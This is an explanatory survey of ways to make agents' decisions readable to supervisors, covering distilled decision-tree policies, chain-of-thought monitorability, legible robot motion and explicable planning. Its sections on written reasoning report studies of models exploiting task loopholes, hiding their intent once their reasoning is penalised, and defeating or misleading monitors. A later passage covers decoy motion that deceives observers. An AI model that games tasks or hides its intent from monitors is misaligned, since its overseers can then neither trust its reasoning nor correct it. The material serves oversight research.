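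A small tree has room for only a few tests, so the weights affect which ones it includes. Suppose there is room for one more. A test of the road surface would correct the tree at 300 quiet crossroads, and a test about the pursuer would correct it at 20 dangerous junctions. If every correction counted equally, the tree would include the road surface test. With the weights, the pursuer test scores 32,000 and the road surface test 3,000, so the tree includes the pursuer test instead. The resulting tree copies the expert less often but avoids the more serious mistakes.

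### What small policies give up

Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies of 15 classes. The classes were linear formulas, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of "oblique" tree (whose questions combine several measurements) and four sizes of very small neural network. About 35,000 of the policies were for classic control problems such as balancing a pole, 5,000 were for simulated robots and only 400 were for Atari video games.

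40,000 policies were too many for people to read, so Kohler and colleagues used two substitutes for reading effort. The time a computer needs to choose one action stands for the effort of working through a single decision, and the program's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two can differ greatly. In a full tree with ten levels of questions, each decision takes 10 questions, but the whole tree contains 1,023.

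To make the comparison fair, they rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that does its arithmetic one line at a time. Without this step, policies of the same class scored almost the same regardless of size, which contradicts studies in which people found larger trees harder to understand. With it, trees ran faster than neural networks, as those studies would suggest. Measured by program size, however, a compact network was sometimes easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

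The small policies almost always matched the expert on the classic control problems, but on the simulated robots and Atari games, even the best distillation method produced policies that performed worse than the expert on average. DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on both the control problems and the robots, so some of the performance loss that people attribute to readable policies may come from a poor method of copying the expert.

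No class of policy was best on every task. In a game of landing a spacecraft, a small neural network offered the best balance of reward and readability. In the table-tennis game Pong, a decision tree offered the best balance, and policies below a certain level of readability failed to solve the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting complexity can stop a policy from fitting chance patterns in its training data. In Seaquest, a submarine game whose state consists of 180 measurements, none of the small policies met their standard for solving it. The number of measurements in the state was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

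This is discouraging for the escort vehicle's designers if its policy has to take in every sensor in a large network. They could summarise the sensor readings first, as the small tree does with its 5 per cent test, but then the summary becomes the part that nobody can read. The Atari policies also relied on a summary, since they received the positions of objects instead of raw pixels.

Readable rules can also be faster to verify, a benefit that the reward doesn't measure. Kohler and colleagues used verification software to check whether a policy could ever choose an action from a given set within a given range of states. For the spacecraft, an engineer might check whether it could ever push downwards when close to the ground. Among small neural networks, the time needed to rule out such an action fell exponentially as the networks became more readable. For an engineer who has to check the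 whole agent after every change, as in the earlier fuel-saving example, faster verification may matter more than the reward lost by using a readable rule.

### Cutting a tree down to size

A distilled tree can still be far too big to read. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the end points that each specify an action. The table shows the average reward on some of their tasks before pruning.

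| Task | Neural network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Spacecraft landing, simple controls | 149 | 233 |
| Spacecraft landing, continuous controls | 262 | 236 |
| Walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

In one version of the spacecraft task, the tree outperformed the network it was trained to imitate, perhaps because the network had overfitted. On the two legged robots, the tree lost roughly half the reward. That is a large loss for a rule that few supervisors would read, since it has 1,024 end points.

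Ringer and Tokic compared three ways of pruning the trees. The method that did best on most tasks counts how often the agent visits each node and tries removing the least visited ones in a batch. It runs the pruned tree on the task and keeps the change only if the reward stays high enough. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries again, until it has found the nodes the policy needs. Rarely visited nodes can be essential. For example, the escort vehicle may need its "turn back" branch on only one mission in fifty, perhaps the one where the pursuer is waiting.

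The test for "high enough" limits both the loss at each step and the total loss. Suppose the original tree earns 200, and the designer accepts a loss of 10 at each step and sets an overall floor of 140. After the first cut, the tree must still earn at least 190. If it earns 192, it must earn at least 182 after the second cut. Small losses can add up, as they do under strict priority with a tolerance, but the tree can't end up earning less than 140.

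In the spacecraft task with continuous controls, the full tree earned about 90 per cent of the network's reward. Pruning it to 121 leaves reduced that to 52 per cent, but pruning further to 32 leaves raised it to 78 per cent. The 32-leaf tree scored 206 points, just above the 200 that counts as solving the task. An engineer who stopped pruning when the reward first fell sharply would have missed this better and much smaller tree.

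Some of that recovery may be luck. The scores varied widely, by about 90 points either way for the tree with 32 leaves, and the neighbouring trees with 31 and 33 leaves did worse. The best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than that tree's true average. Kohler and colleagues dealt with this by rerunning each selected policy on 100 new episodes.

Ringer and Tokic record every accepted cut and its effect on the reward, so that an auditor can review them. They did not test whether people understood the pruned trees, and they accept that a larger tree with clear questions may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure ones. For example, "Is the exit within three junctions?" is easier to understand than a threshold on the fourth joint's angular velocity. The studies of readable policies therefore measure the performance lost by making a policy readable fairly well, but they hardly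 measure the gain in trust.

### Written reasoning in language models

Nobody has a way to distil a large language model into a decision tree that a user could read. But many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the reasoning can affect the answer rather than just explain it afterwards. Models generally do worse on hard problems when they aren't allowed to write out their reasoning first.

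The supervisor can predict every turn the escort vehicle makes by reading its decision tree, because the tree determines the turn. A language model's written reasoning isn't a readable policy in this full sense, because the model also does a great deal of computing that never appears as text. Two models could write the same reasoning and give different answers.

Researchers measure how useful an agent's written reasoning is by giving it to a monitor, usually another language model, which tries to detect properties of the agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the monitor's ability to predict these properties. In one kind of test, researchers plant a hint in a question, find the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the monitor can see the hint's influence in the reasoning.

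A common score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. If it catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent, the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25.

OpenAI tested models in 24 environments, and in almost every one, a monitor that read the models' reasoning did much better than one that saw only their actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. But most of the leading models were only "fairly" monitorable, and scores were very low on a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

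Earlier results show that a model's written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. But an omission doesn't always make the reasoning useless. According to the same report, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

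### What reasoning that people can follow costs

Training a model for readability reduced its accuracy in one early attempt. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could check. People with limited time also found these solutions easier to check, but the model got fewer answers right than one trained only for correctness.

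OpenAI's later work found a different trade-off. It trained a family of models, varying the computing used for initial training by a factor of 100. It then gave them all the same further training on mathematics, science and programming, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing the smaller model needs and the slight loss of ability compared with using that computing on the larger model.

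The tax arises when the smaller model's extra words outweigh its savings on each word. If it needs a tenth as much computing per word but writes 15 times as many words, its answer takes one and a half times as much computing. The user may also wait longer, a delay OpenAI left out of its comparison. That may not matter much for an agent that books travel, but for the escort vehicle, ten more seconds of reasoning at a junction could be worse than a slightly less readable decision.

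OpenAI describes the loss of ability as small, and the result is plausible, since a smaller model is less able to work things out without writing them down. But the researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. They also measured ability on the same kinds of tasks the models had trained on.

Models' reasoning sometimes appears to become readable without being trained for readability. Language models now learn much of their reasoning skill through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and several teams had noticed that this training also made the reasoning easier to monitor at first. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested when this happens by training two small models on different mixtures of mathematics, programming, science and instruction-following (requests with explicit constraints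 that the answer must satisfy).

The gains came early and depended on the training data. With mathematics alone, the monitorability score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps of training, and its later peak was 0.04 lower. With science alone, it rose by 0.06 early on and then stopped improving. Instruction-following alone produced the largest early gain, 0.17, but was the only mixture that did not consistently improve the models' ability.

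The best results came from training on the other subjects first and on instruction-following afterwards. The larger model's score peaked at 0.64, compared with 0.54 without any instruction-following training, and the smaller model's peaked at 0.57, compared with 0.42. The extra stage took 600 more steps, so this assurance requires more computation during training but not at every answer.

Ability and monitorability rose together in some subjects, but in others one rose as the other fell. Allowing longer reasoning during training could improve performance while holding back monitorability. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning makes models easier to monitor, although OpenAI varied the length of reasoning when the models were in use, while Xiong and colleagues varied the limit during training.

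Xiong and colleagues also looked inside the models to see what had changed. The gains were associated with more predictable answers and more attention to the user's question, but not with answers that depended more on the written reasoning. The reasoning had become a better guide to the model's behaviour, even though the model was not following it more closely as a rule.

### Penalising what the model writes

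If an engineer finds a bad branch in the escort vehicle's decision tree, they can delete it, and the vehicle will stop taking that action. Penalising a language model whenever it writes about doing something wrong in its reasoning may not stop the model from doing it.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that sometimes exploited loopholes in programming tasks and often stated the plan openly in their reasoning. Penalising those statements did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and it led the models to hide their intent. Anyone who judged such a model by its written reasoning would think it had improved more than it had. OpenAI recommended that developers not apply strong pressure of this kind to the reasoning of their most advanced models.

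Changing a branch of the tree changes the turn because the branch causes it, but a sentence in a model's reasoning may be only a sign of what the model is going to do. This difference explains the result. Training that penalises the sentence rewards any change that removes it, including one that leaves the behaviour alone. Similarly, penalising the escort vehicle for each log entry about driving on the pavement could stop the entries before it stopped the driving.

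The value of such reasoning as an assurance therefore depends on developers' restraint. They can read it and act on what they find, for example by fixing a task that has a loophole, but training the model to write something more reassuring weakens the assurance. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the Google model of that name, quotes the model's safety report, in which Google adopts this policy and commits to "avoid training directly against our monitors". Google thereby gives up an easy source of training signal to keep the reasoning informative.

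A company can break such a policy by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic mistakenly exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to training pressure in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. A user who reads a model's reasoning cannot tell whether it was exposed to similar pressure during training.

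A badly chosen reward may also make an agent's reasoning harder to monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained open models on rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, and monitors reading the models' reasoning then mostly failed to notice that behaviour. The highest g-mean² score for any model and task was 0.34, not far above the 0.25 that guessing can achieve. The reasoning often looked compliant or shrank to short phrases with no useful information. A much stronger monitor raised the scores by only about 0.1 on average, so the main problem was the reasoning text rather than the monitor.

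OpenAI's measurements are more reassuring. Over two large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. Both findings can be true if ordinary training contains few rewards as bad as those in the experiments. But OpenAI measured only two runs, and it accepts that much larger ones could have a different effect.

Some evidence also suggests that models cannot easily control their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers asked models to obey rules about their reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. Most models managed this less than 10 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking managed it in 0.3 per cent of long pieces of reasoning. Newer models may be better at it. Mowshowitz reads Google's report as showing that Gemini 4 Argon's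 reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often defeat monitoring in tests that give it a reason to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. If that is right, the reasoning is most dependable on tasks the model needs reasoning to solve.

### When a readable account misleads

Seeing more of an agent's reasoning does not always help a reviewer. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked the records of another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning.

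OpenAI's documentation does not explain the drop or give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reasoning may have supplied a plausible justification for each action, which the monitor accepted. The Institute also points out that models from one family may share blind spots, much as the escort vehicle's planner and its risk check fail together when they use the same sensor. The Institute had temporarily used only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, at OpenAI's request, and says this made its evaluations less effective.

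A human supervisor might be misled in the same way. Suppose the vehicle drives past a sensor that is sounding an alarm, and writes that this sensor often gives false alarms in the rain. A supervisor with only the map would probably stop the vehicle, but one who also reads this explanation may let it continue, even if the explanation had nothing to do with the decision. With the decision tree, the supervisor could check for a branch about rain and find none.

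Designers can reduce this risk by having one monitor check the actions alone and another check the reasoning, and investigating if either flags a problem. Under this rule, the second monitor in the simulation could not have cancelled the first one's warnings. Using two monitors requires more computing and produces more false alarms.

Asking the model about its answer afterwards takes less compute, because a developer can do it only for doubtful cases. OpenAI asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had made meaningful use of a hint, and this improved monitoring, particularly when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the model wrote before replying, and monitoring improved less when the monitor was given only the replies.

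## Movement and plans that show what the agent intends

A supervisor watching the escort vehicle from a distance may not have time to read a decision tree or a page of written reasoning, but can still see where the vehicle is going. If it drives straight up to a fork, its path fits both branches until it turns, so a supervisor who objects to one branch finds out late that the vehicle is taking it. A planner can avoid this by choosing movements that reveal the goal earlier, though this usually makes the route longer.

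### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People write their diaries in whatever way comes easily, but they write more carefully when someone else has to read the note.

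Moving as people expect and showing the goal early conflict when several goals are plausible. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together. Someone who knows the target expects a straight reach, but for most of the way a straight reach would suit the other bottle nearly as well. If the arm first swings out to the side, away from the other bottle, the target is clear almost at once, but someone who knew the target would not have expected the swing. With only one bottle on the table, a straight reach is expected and also makes the target clear early.

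### How an observer infers the goal

To plan legible motion, the robot needs a model of the person watching. Dragan and colleagues assume that observers expect efficient movement, so they favour whichever goal makes the path so far look least wasteful. Let C be the cost of the path so far, V(G) the cost of the cheapest way to finish at goal G from the present position, and V₀(G) the cost of the cheapest whole path to G from the start. Then

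P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[C + V(G) − V₀(G)]) × P(G),

where P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G beforehand. The expression in square brackets is the detour the robot must be making if G is its goal. The smaller the detour, the more probable the goal.

Suppose the escort vehicle is crossing an open square with two exits, equally far from where it started and equally likely beforehand. It is making for the left one. After a few seconds of driving straight at it, the remaining cost is 4.0 to the left exit and 4.2 to the right. C and V₀ are the same for both exits and cancel out, so the left exit's probability is

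exp(−4.0) / [exp(−4.0) + exp(−4.2)] = 0.55,

which is hardly better than a coin toss. If the vehicle swings out to the left instead, the remaining costs might be 4.3 and 5.8, and the probability rises to 0.82. The vehicle now has further to go than if it had driven straight, but the right exit has become a much worse explanation of its path.

The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement and gives more weight to early moments:

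legibility = Σ (T − t) P(true goal | path up to t) / Σ (T − t),

where T is the duration. The table applies it to four moments with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The probabilities after the first moment are invented.

| Path | First moment | Second | Third | Fourth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Swings left | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

An algorithm starts with the straight path and adjusts it little by little to raise the score. This produces exaggeration, a standard animation technique, without anyone programming it in.

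Dragan and Srinivasa show that with two goals, the score can keep rising as the path bends further away from the wrong goal, so they limit the cost of the whole path to C(path) ≤ β. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) describes an alternative that subtracts λ times the path's cost from the score. This has the usual drawbacks of a weighted sum.

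### Whether people read the movements as intended

In their first study, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. Some participants knew the target, drew the path they expected, then rated how well the path in the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. On a score that combined speed and correctness, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. The effect was real but small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

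The predictable paths matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. A planner built on the assumption that everyone expects a straight line will be wrong about all three people.

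The second study tested the limit on detours with 320 people and seven versions of the dot's path, from straight to a very wide swing. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then stopped rising. It did not clearly fall at higher limits, because most viewers of the widest swings guessed the goal within moments and stopped the video. So Dragan and Srinivasa showed 90 people the first half of a path and then asked them to guess the goal. Confidence in the right answer was highest at β = 40. At β = 320, people were more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal, an option the observer model leaves out. If a vehicle swings too wide, its supervisor may likewise conclude that it has broken down.

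In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tried legible motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and reports better performance and higher ratings of trust and comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that legible motion may also help people give the robot more informative feedback.

### Crowded scenes and observers with a partial view

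Exaggeration helps less when there are other goals on both sides of the intended one. Suppose the square has three exits and the vehicle wants the middle one. If it drives straight, with remaining costs of 4.2, 4.0 and 4.2, the middle exit's probability is 0.38. If it swings left and the costs become 3.9, 4.3 and 5.8, the right exit becomes unlikely, but the left one now has a probability of 0.55 and the middle one 0.37. In Dragan and Srinivasa's three-goal example, too, the most legible path to the middle goal was the straight one. Obstacles cause a different problem. To signal a goal on the far side of an obstacle, their planner took the robot closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, which is unlikely to reassure a supervisor and could set off a safety filter.

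The score also assumes that the observer sees everything. A robot waiter's customers don't, so *Legibot* (2024) describes each observer by their position and the direction they are facing. In simulations from *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026), a path designed to be as legible as possible to someone with a full view scored 0.333 for an observer who could see only part of the area, while a straight line scored 0.440. Its wide curve had taken the robot out of the observer's sight. A planner that allowed for the limited view scored 0.452, only slightly better than the straight line, because staying in view meant heading towards the wrong goals.

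The same work addresses the escort vehicle's need to let the supervisor, but not the pursuer, learn where it is going. The planner of Yammanuru and colleagues adds up how legible the path is to each friendly observer and how illegible it is to each hostile one, counting only the stretches each observer can see. The planner can head for a decoy goal while a hostile observer is watching, or it can stay out of that observer's view.

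| Path | Legibility to the friendly observer | Legibility to the hostile observer |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| Out of the hostile observer's view | 0.540 | 0 |

In this layout the two fields of view overlapped only partly, so the robot could inform one observer and avoid the other. When one field of view lay entirely inside the other, secrecy made the robot's movement less legible to the friendly observer. In one such case, legibility fell from 0.442 to 0.369. These scores were computed for a robot on an open plane with stationary observers whose fields of view it knows, and planning for a moving pursuer would be harder.

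### Adjustable expressiveness

If the supervisor already knows the destination, the swing to the left wastes time, so a designer may want to adjust legibility to the situation. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner with a setting that runs from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible).

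A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise step by step. Shi and colleagues used a formula to generate a large, varied set of curves to each target, so nobody had to demonstrate them. They ranked the curves by how early they revealed the target and trained a diffusion model to produce a path of any requested rank. A second model turns the path into robot movements.

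In a simulated task, a robot arm had to reach for one of two blocks. The score measured how far the arm stayed from the wrong block, giving more weight to early moments. With the dial at 1, the most legible setting, the new planner scored 3.88 for one block and 3.95 for the other. An ordinary diffusion planner scored 3.05 and 3.24, and Legibility Diffuser, an earlier system that produces only highly legible motion, scored 3.85 and 3.95. All three reached the right block every time. The new planner's most legible paths are therefore about as good as Legibility Diffuser's, and its advantage is that users can adjust how legible the motion is. No people took part in the test, so nobody yet knows whether motion at a setting of 0.5 looks half as expressive to a human observer.

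Someone or something still has to decide how much the agent exaggerates its movement. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises Legibility Diffuser for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and for relying on weights that an engineer tunes by hand. The escort vehicle would need little exaggeration where the exits are far apart and more where they are close together.

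When a robot helps with a person's own task, as in an assistance game, its goal is the person's goal, which it has to infer. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the robot move in a way that shows which goal it has inferred, and signal its confidence by how much control it takes. The person can then correct a wrong guess before the robot has done much based on it.

### Showing what the agent tried and could not do

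Legible motion assumes that the agent will reach its goal. If a robot grips a cup that is too heavy to lift, it may stop, and an onlooker can't tell whether it was trying to lift the cup, push it or only grip it.

Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, generate a movement that shows both what a robot is trying to do and what is stopping it. The planner keeps the hand where it got stuck and looks for a smooth movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base do what the hand would have done. When a cup is too heavy to lift, the elbow rises while the hand stays on the cup. When a shelf will not move, the whole robot leans towards it. The robot makes the attempt quickly, returns at a moderate speed and repeats this twice.

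Copying the joint angles of a successful lift, the more obvious approach, made the elbow go down, which does not look like lifting. In the main study, 120 people each watched a robot attempt one of five impossible tasks. Half saw the new movements, and half saw the robot just repeat the failed action. Of those who saw the new movements, 95 per cent ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60 per cent of the others. They also ranked the correct cause of the failure higher, at an average of 2.0 out of five compared with 3.0.

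Participants then rated the robot with the expressive movements as more trustworthy and a better teammate than the other robot. Both had failed at the same task, so the higher rating can't reflect greater ability at it. Participants may have valued being able to see the robot's limits, or they may just have liked a livelier robot. The method covers only failures in which the hand can't move where it needs to go, so it provides no equivalent gesture for a robot that fails because it can't see the cup.

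The escort vehicle's false start towards road A, in Israelsen and Ahmed's example of human-like behaviour, works in much the same way.

### From movements to plans

A vehicle can make each turn legibly and still follow a route that confuses its supervisor. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) discusses research that extends legibility to longer plans by modelling how each action changes an observer's beliefs about the goal. When the observer already knows the goal, the relevant property is explicability, which is how closely the agent's plan matches the one the observer expects.

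Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, have the agent choose the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × distance(π, expected plan),

where α sets how much extra cost the agent will accept to be less surprising. One simple distance is the share of actions that appear in only one of the two plans. Suppose the supervisor expects the escort vehicle to take the main road, the bridge and the exit road, in 13 minutes. The vehicle could take the main road, a ford and the exit road in 10. The plans contain four different actions between them and have two in common, so the distance is 0.5. The vehicle will use the bridge if α is above 6, because the surprise then counts for more than the three minutes.

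The plan an observer expects is in the observer's head, and there is no common-sense rule for predicting it, like "move in a straight line" for motion. Zhang and colleagues had people label each action in example plans with the task it seemed to serve, or leave it blank if it made no sense. They trained a statistical model to predict these labels, and the planner then favoured plans with few predicted blanks. In simulated rover missions, the resulting plans were 0.4 to 12 per cent longer.

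They also tried it on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy but looked the same as the others, so the robot's optimal plan sometimes took more steps than seemed necessary. Thirteen people labelled plans for eight such problems. They could make sense of 97.3 per cent of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8 per cent in the optimal ones, and on average scored the plans 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues had picked problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary problems.

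Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, instead wrote a second model of the agent, as its observers imagine it. For a simulated driverless car, they asked 20 licensed drivers what such a car should do. All 20 wanted it to signal before changing lanes, but they split nine to eleven on whether it should signal as soon as it drifts from the centre of the lane, so the researchers left that rule out of the model. A car that changes lanes and then signals performs the expected actions in the wrong order, which the simple distance above would miss. The researchers therefore added two measures, which compare how the actions enable one another and what states the plans pass through, and learned from people's ratings how to combine the three.

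People found the explicable plans easier to understand on all 13 test problems. On six of these, no plan was more efficient than the explicable one, since signalling first takes no longer than signalling last. On the other seven, the explicable plan was less efficient than the best alternative. The loss of efficiency was more obvious for a delivery robot that could carry a drink and an electronic device on one tray. People expected it to make separate trips in case the drink spilled, and every explicable plan was less efficient.

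### Changing the plan or explaining it

The vehicle could also take the ford and tell the supervisor that the water is low. That would be a supplemental assurance, whereas switching to the bridge is an integral one. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, put both into a single objective. The agent minimises

|E| + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the cheapest plan),

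where |E| is the number of facts it has to explain. Once the user knows those facts, the chosen plan must be the best one by the user's own lights. Here a high α favours explaining, because it makes departures from the cheapest plan expensive.

The algorithm starts from the user's picture of the situation and corrects one fact at a time. For each corrected picture, it finds the best plan and computes the objective. It stops when the agent's own best plan also looks best to the user, and returns the best combination of plan and corrections it has found. Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot in a damaged building. The robot's commander has an old map and expects it to take a route that is now blocked. The robot can clear some rubble and take a fairly similar route, which requires it to report one change to the map, or take a quicker route through collapsed walls, which requires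 it to report three.

In the experiment, 27 people each played the commander on 12 maps. They had to decide whether the robot's route was the best one or only workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. Some routes were optimal for the robot, some matched the commander's map, and some were a compromise.

| Plan | Average number of facts to explain | Average cost of the plan |
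|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the commander expects | 0 | 16 |

If these averages described a single mission, the robot would follow the commander's expectations when α is below about 0.13, compromise when α is between 0.13 and 0.5, and explain everything when α is higher. Avoiding explanations altogether nearly triples the cost of the plan, but explaining one fact removes most of that increase.

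Participants asked for far fewer explanations when the plan matched their map, but they still asked for one about a third of the time. The scoring may have encouraged this, since it penalized mistakes more than requests for explanations. People also find it hard to tell whether a route is the best one, even on their own map. The compromise plan shortened the explanations but prompted about as many requests as the most efficient plan, because both looked wrong to the commander. A supervisor who is too busy to ask for explanations gains little from such a compromise.

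*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account of the same experiment. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly, and most said their trust in the robot had grown. However, everyone had seen a mixture of plans, so the answers do not show whether changed plans or explained ones increased trust more. In a separate study, people who had to explain a route to a colleague with a faulty map mostly listed every difference between the maps. When told to be brief, most gave only the facts that mattered.

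Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the 2017 objective counts the length of an explanation but not the effort of understanding it. The search can also be slow. On one planning problem about a robot barman, it took 19 seconds when the user was wrong about two facts and more than an hour and a half when the user was wrong about ten, which is too long for an escort vehicle to wait at a junction.

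### When the observer's expectations are wrong or unknown

All these methods depend on a model of what someone expects. *SLOT-V* (2022) points out that engineers usually write this model by hand, and proposes learning it from examples instead. But five people imagined HERB's reach in five different ways, which suggests that a model that fits people on average may fit few individuals well. Dragan and Srinivasa also consider teaching people how a robot moves. Their early results suggest that familiarity helps when the motion is fairly natural, but much less when it is not.

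An accurate model of what the supervisor expects can be more dangerous than a wrong one if the supervisor expects something unsafe. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a user may not know about some of the robot's safety constraints. Suppose a flood has weakened the bridge, and the vehicle has detected this but the supervisor has not. With a high enough α, a planner that trades plan cost against surprise will send the vehicle over the bridge, and the supervisor won't find this odd. A designer can prevent this by capping the risk first and letting the planner pursue explicability only among the plans within the cap. If all of those plans look strange to the supervisor, the vehicle has to explain the one it chooses.

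An agent that does what people expect can mislead them, even when no one gets hurt. Kulkarni and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an agent that conforms to or reinforces a mistaken belief is being deceptive. A supervisor who always sees the vehicle take the bridge will keep believing the bridge is the best route, and may order another convoy to use it.

The mathematics of legibility can also be used for deception. The path that gave the left exit a probability of 0.82 could equally well disguise a trip to the right exit, provided the vehicle turned back in time. Yammanuru and colleagues use the ordinary legibility score for their decoy strategy, but replace the true goal with a false one. They also describe earlier work by Dragan and others on robots that switch between apparent goals or keep every goal looking equally likely. Zhang and colleagues suggest minimising explicability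 to confuse an enemy.

An escort vehicle needs some of this deception to escape its pursuer. But the supervisor sees the same movements, and an early swing to the left shows only which exit the planner is making look likely. The swing is good evidence of the vehicle's true goal only if the supervisor knows that the planner is making that goal as legible as possible. Yammanuru and colleagues expect that a hostile observer who repeatedly sees the same decoy may learn to recognise it. A supervisor who has watched the vehicle fool the pursuer also has reason to interpret its next swing more carefully.

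## Asking for help and declining tasks

Legible movement helps only once the escort vehicle has chosen a goal. If the vehicle is unsure which road to take, it can stop and ask the supervisor, or decline to continue.

Asking for help is an integral assurance if the planner treats it as one of the available actions, with its own penalty and consequences. Displaying a confidence score is a supplemental assurance. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), for example, a robot simulated each task 100 times and then displayed a message such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The message informed the user but did not change the robot's policy.

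### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the vehicle reaches a fork where one road is worth +10 and the other −20, and it is 70 per cent confident that the north road is the good one. Taking the north road is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the supervisor knows which road is good, the vehicle can ask and then always take that road, so asking is worth 10 minus a penalty, which includes the delay, the demand on the supervisor's attention and the danger of standing still. The vehicle should therefore ask if the penalty is less than 9.

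The 9 points are the value of information. In general,

value of asking = E[max E(U | a, answer)] − max E(U | a),

where U is the value of the outcome, each maximum is over the actions a open to the agent, and the outer average is over the answers the user might give. An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does.

Suppose the supervisor names the wrong road one time in ten. Following the answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the vehicle should ask only if the penalty for asking is less than 6. It should still follow an answer that contradicts its estimate. If the supervisor says "south", Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent, that the south road is the good one. A supervisor who was wrong three times in ten would not help, since the vehicle is wrong that often by itself.

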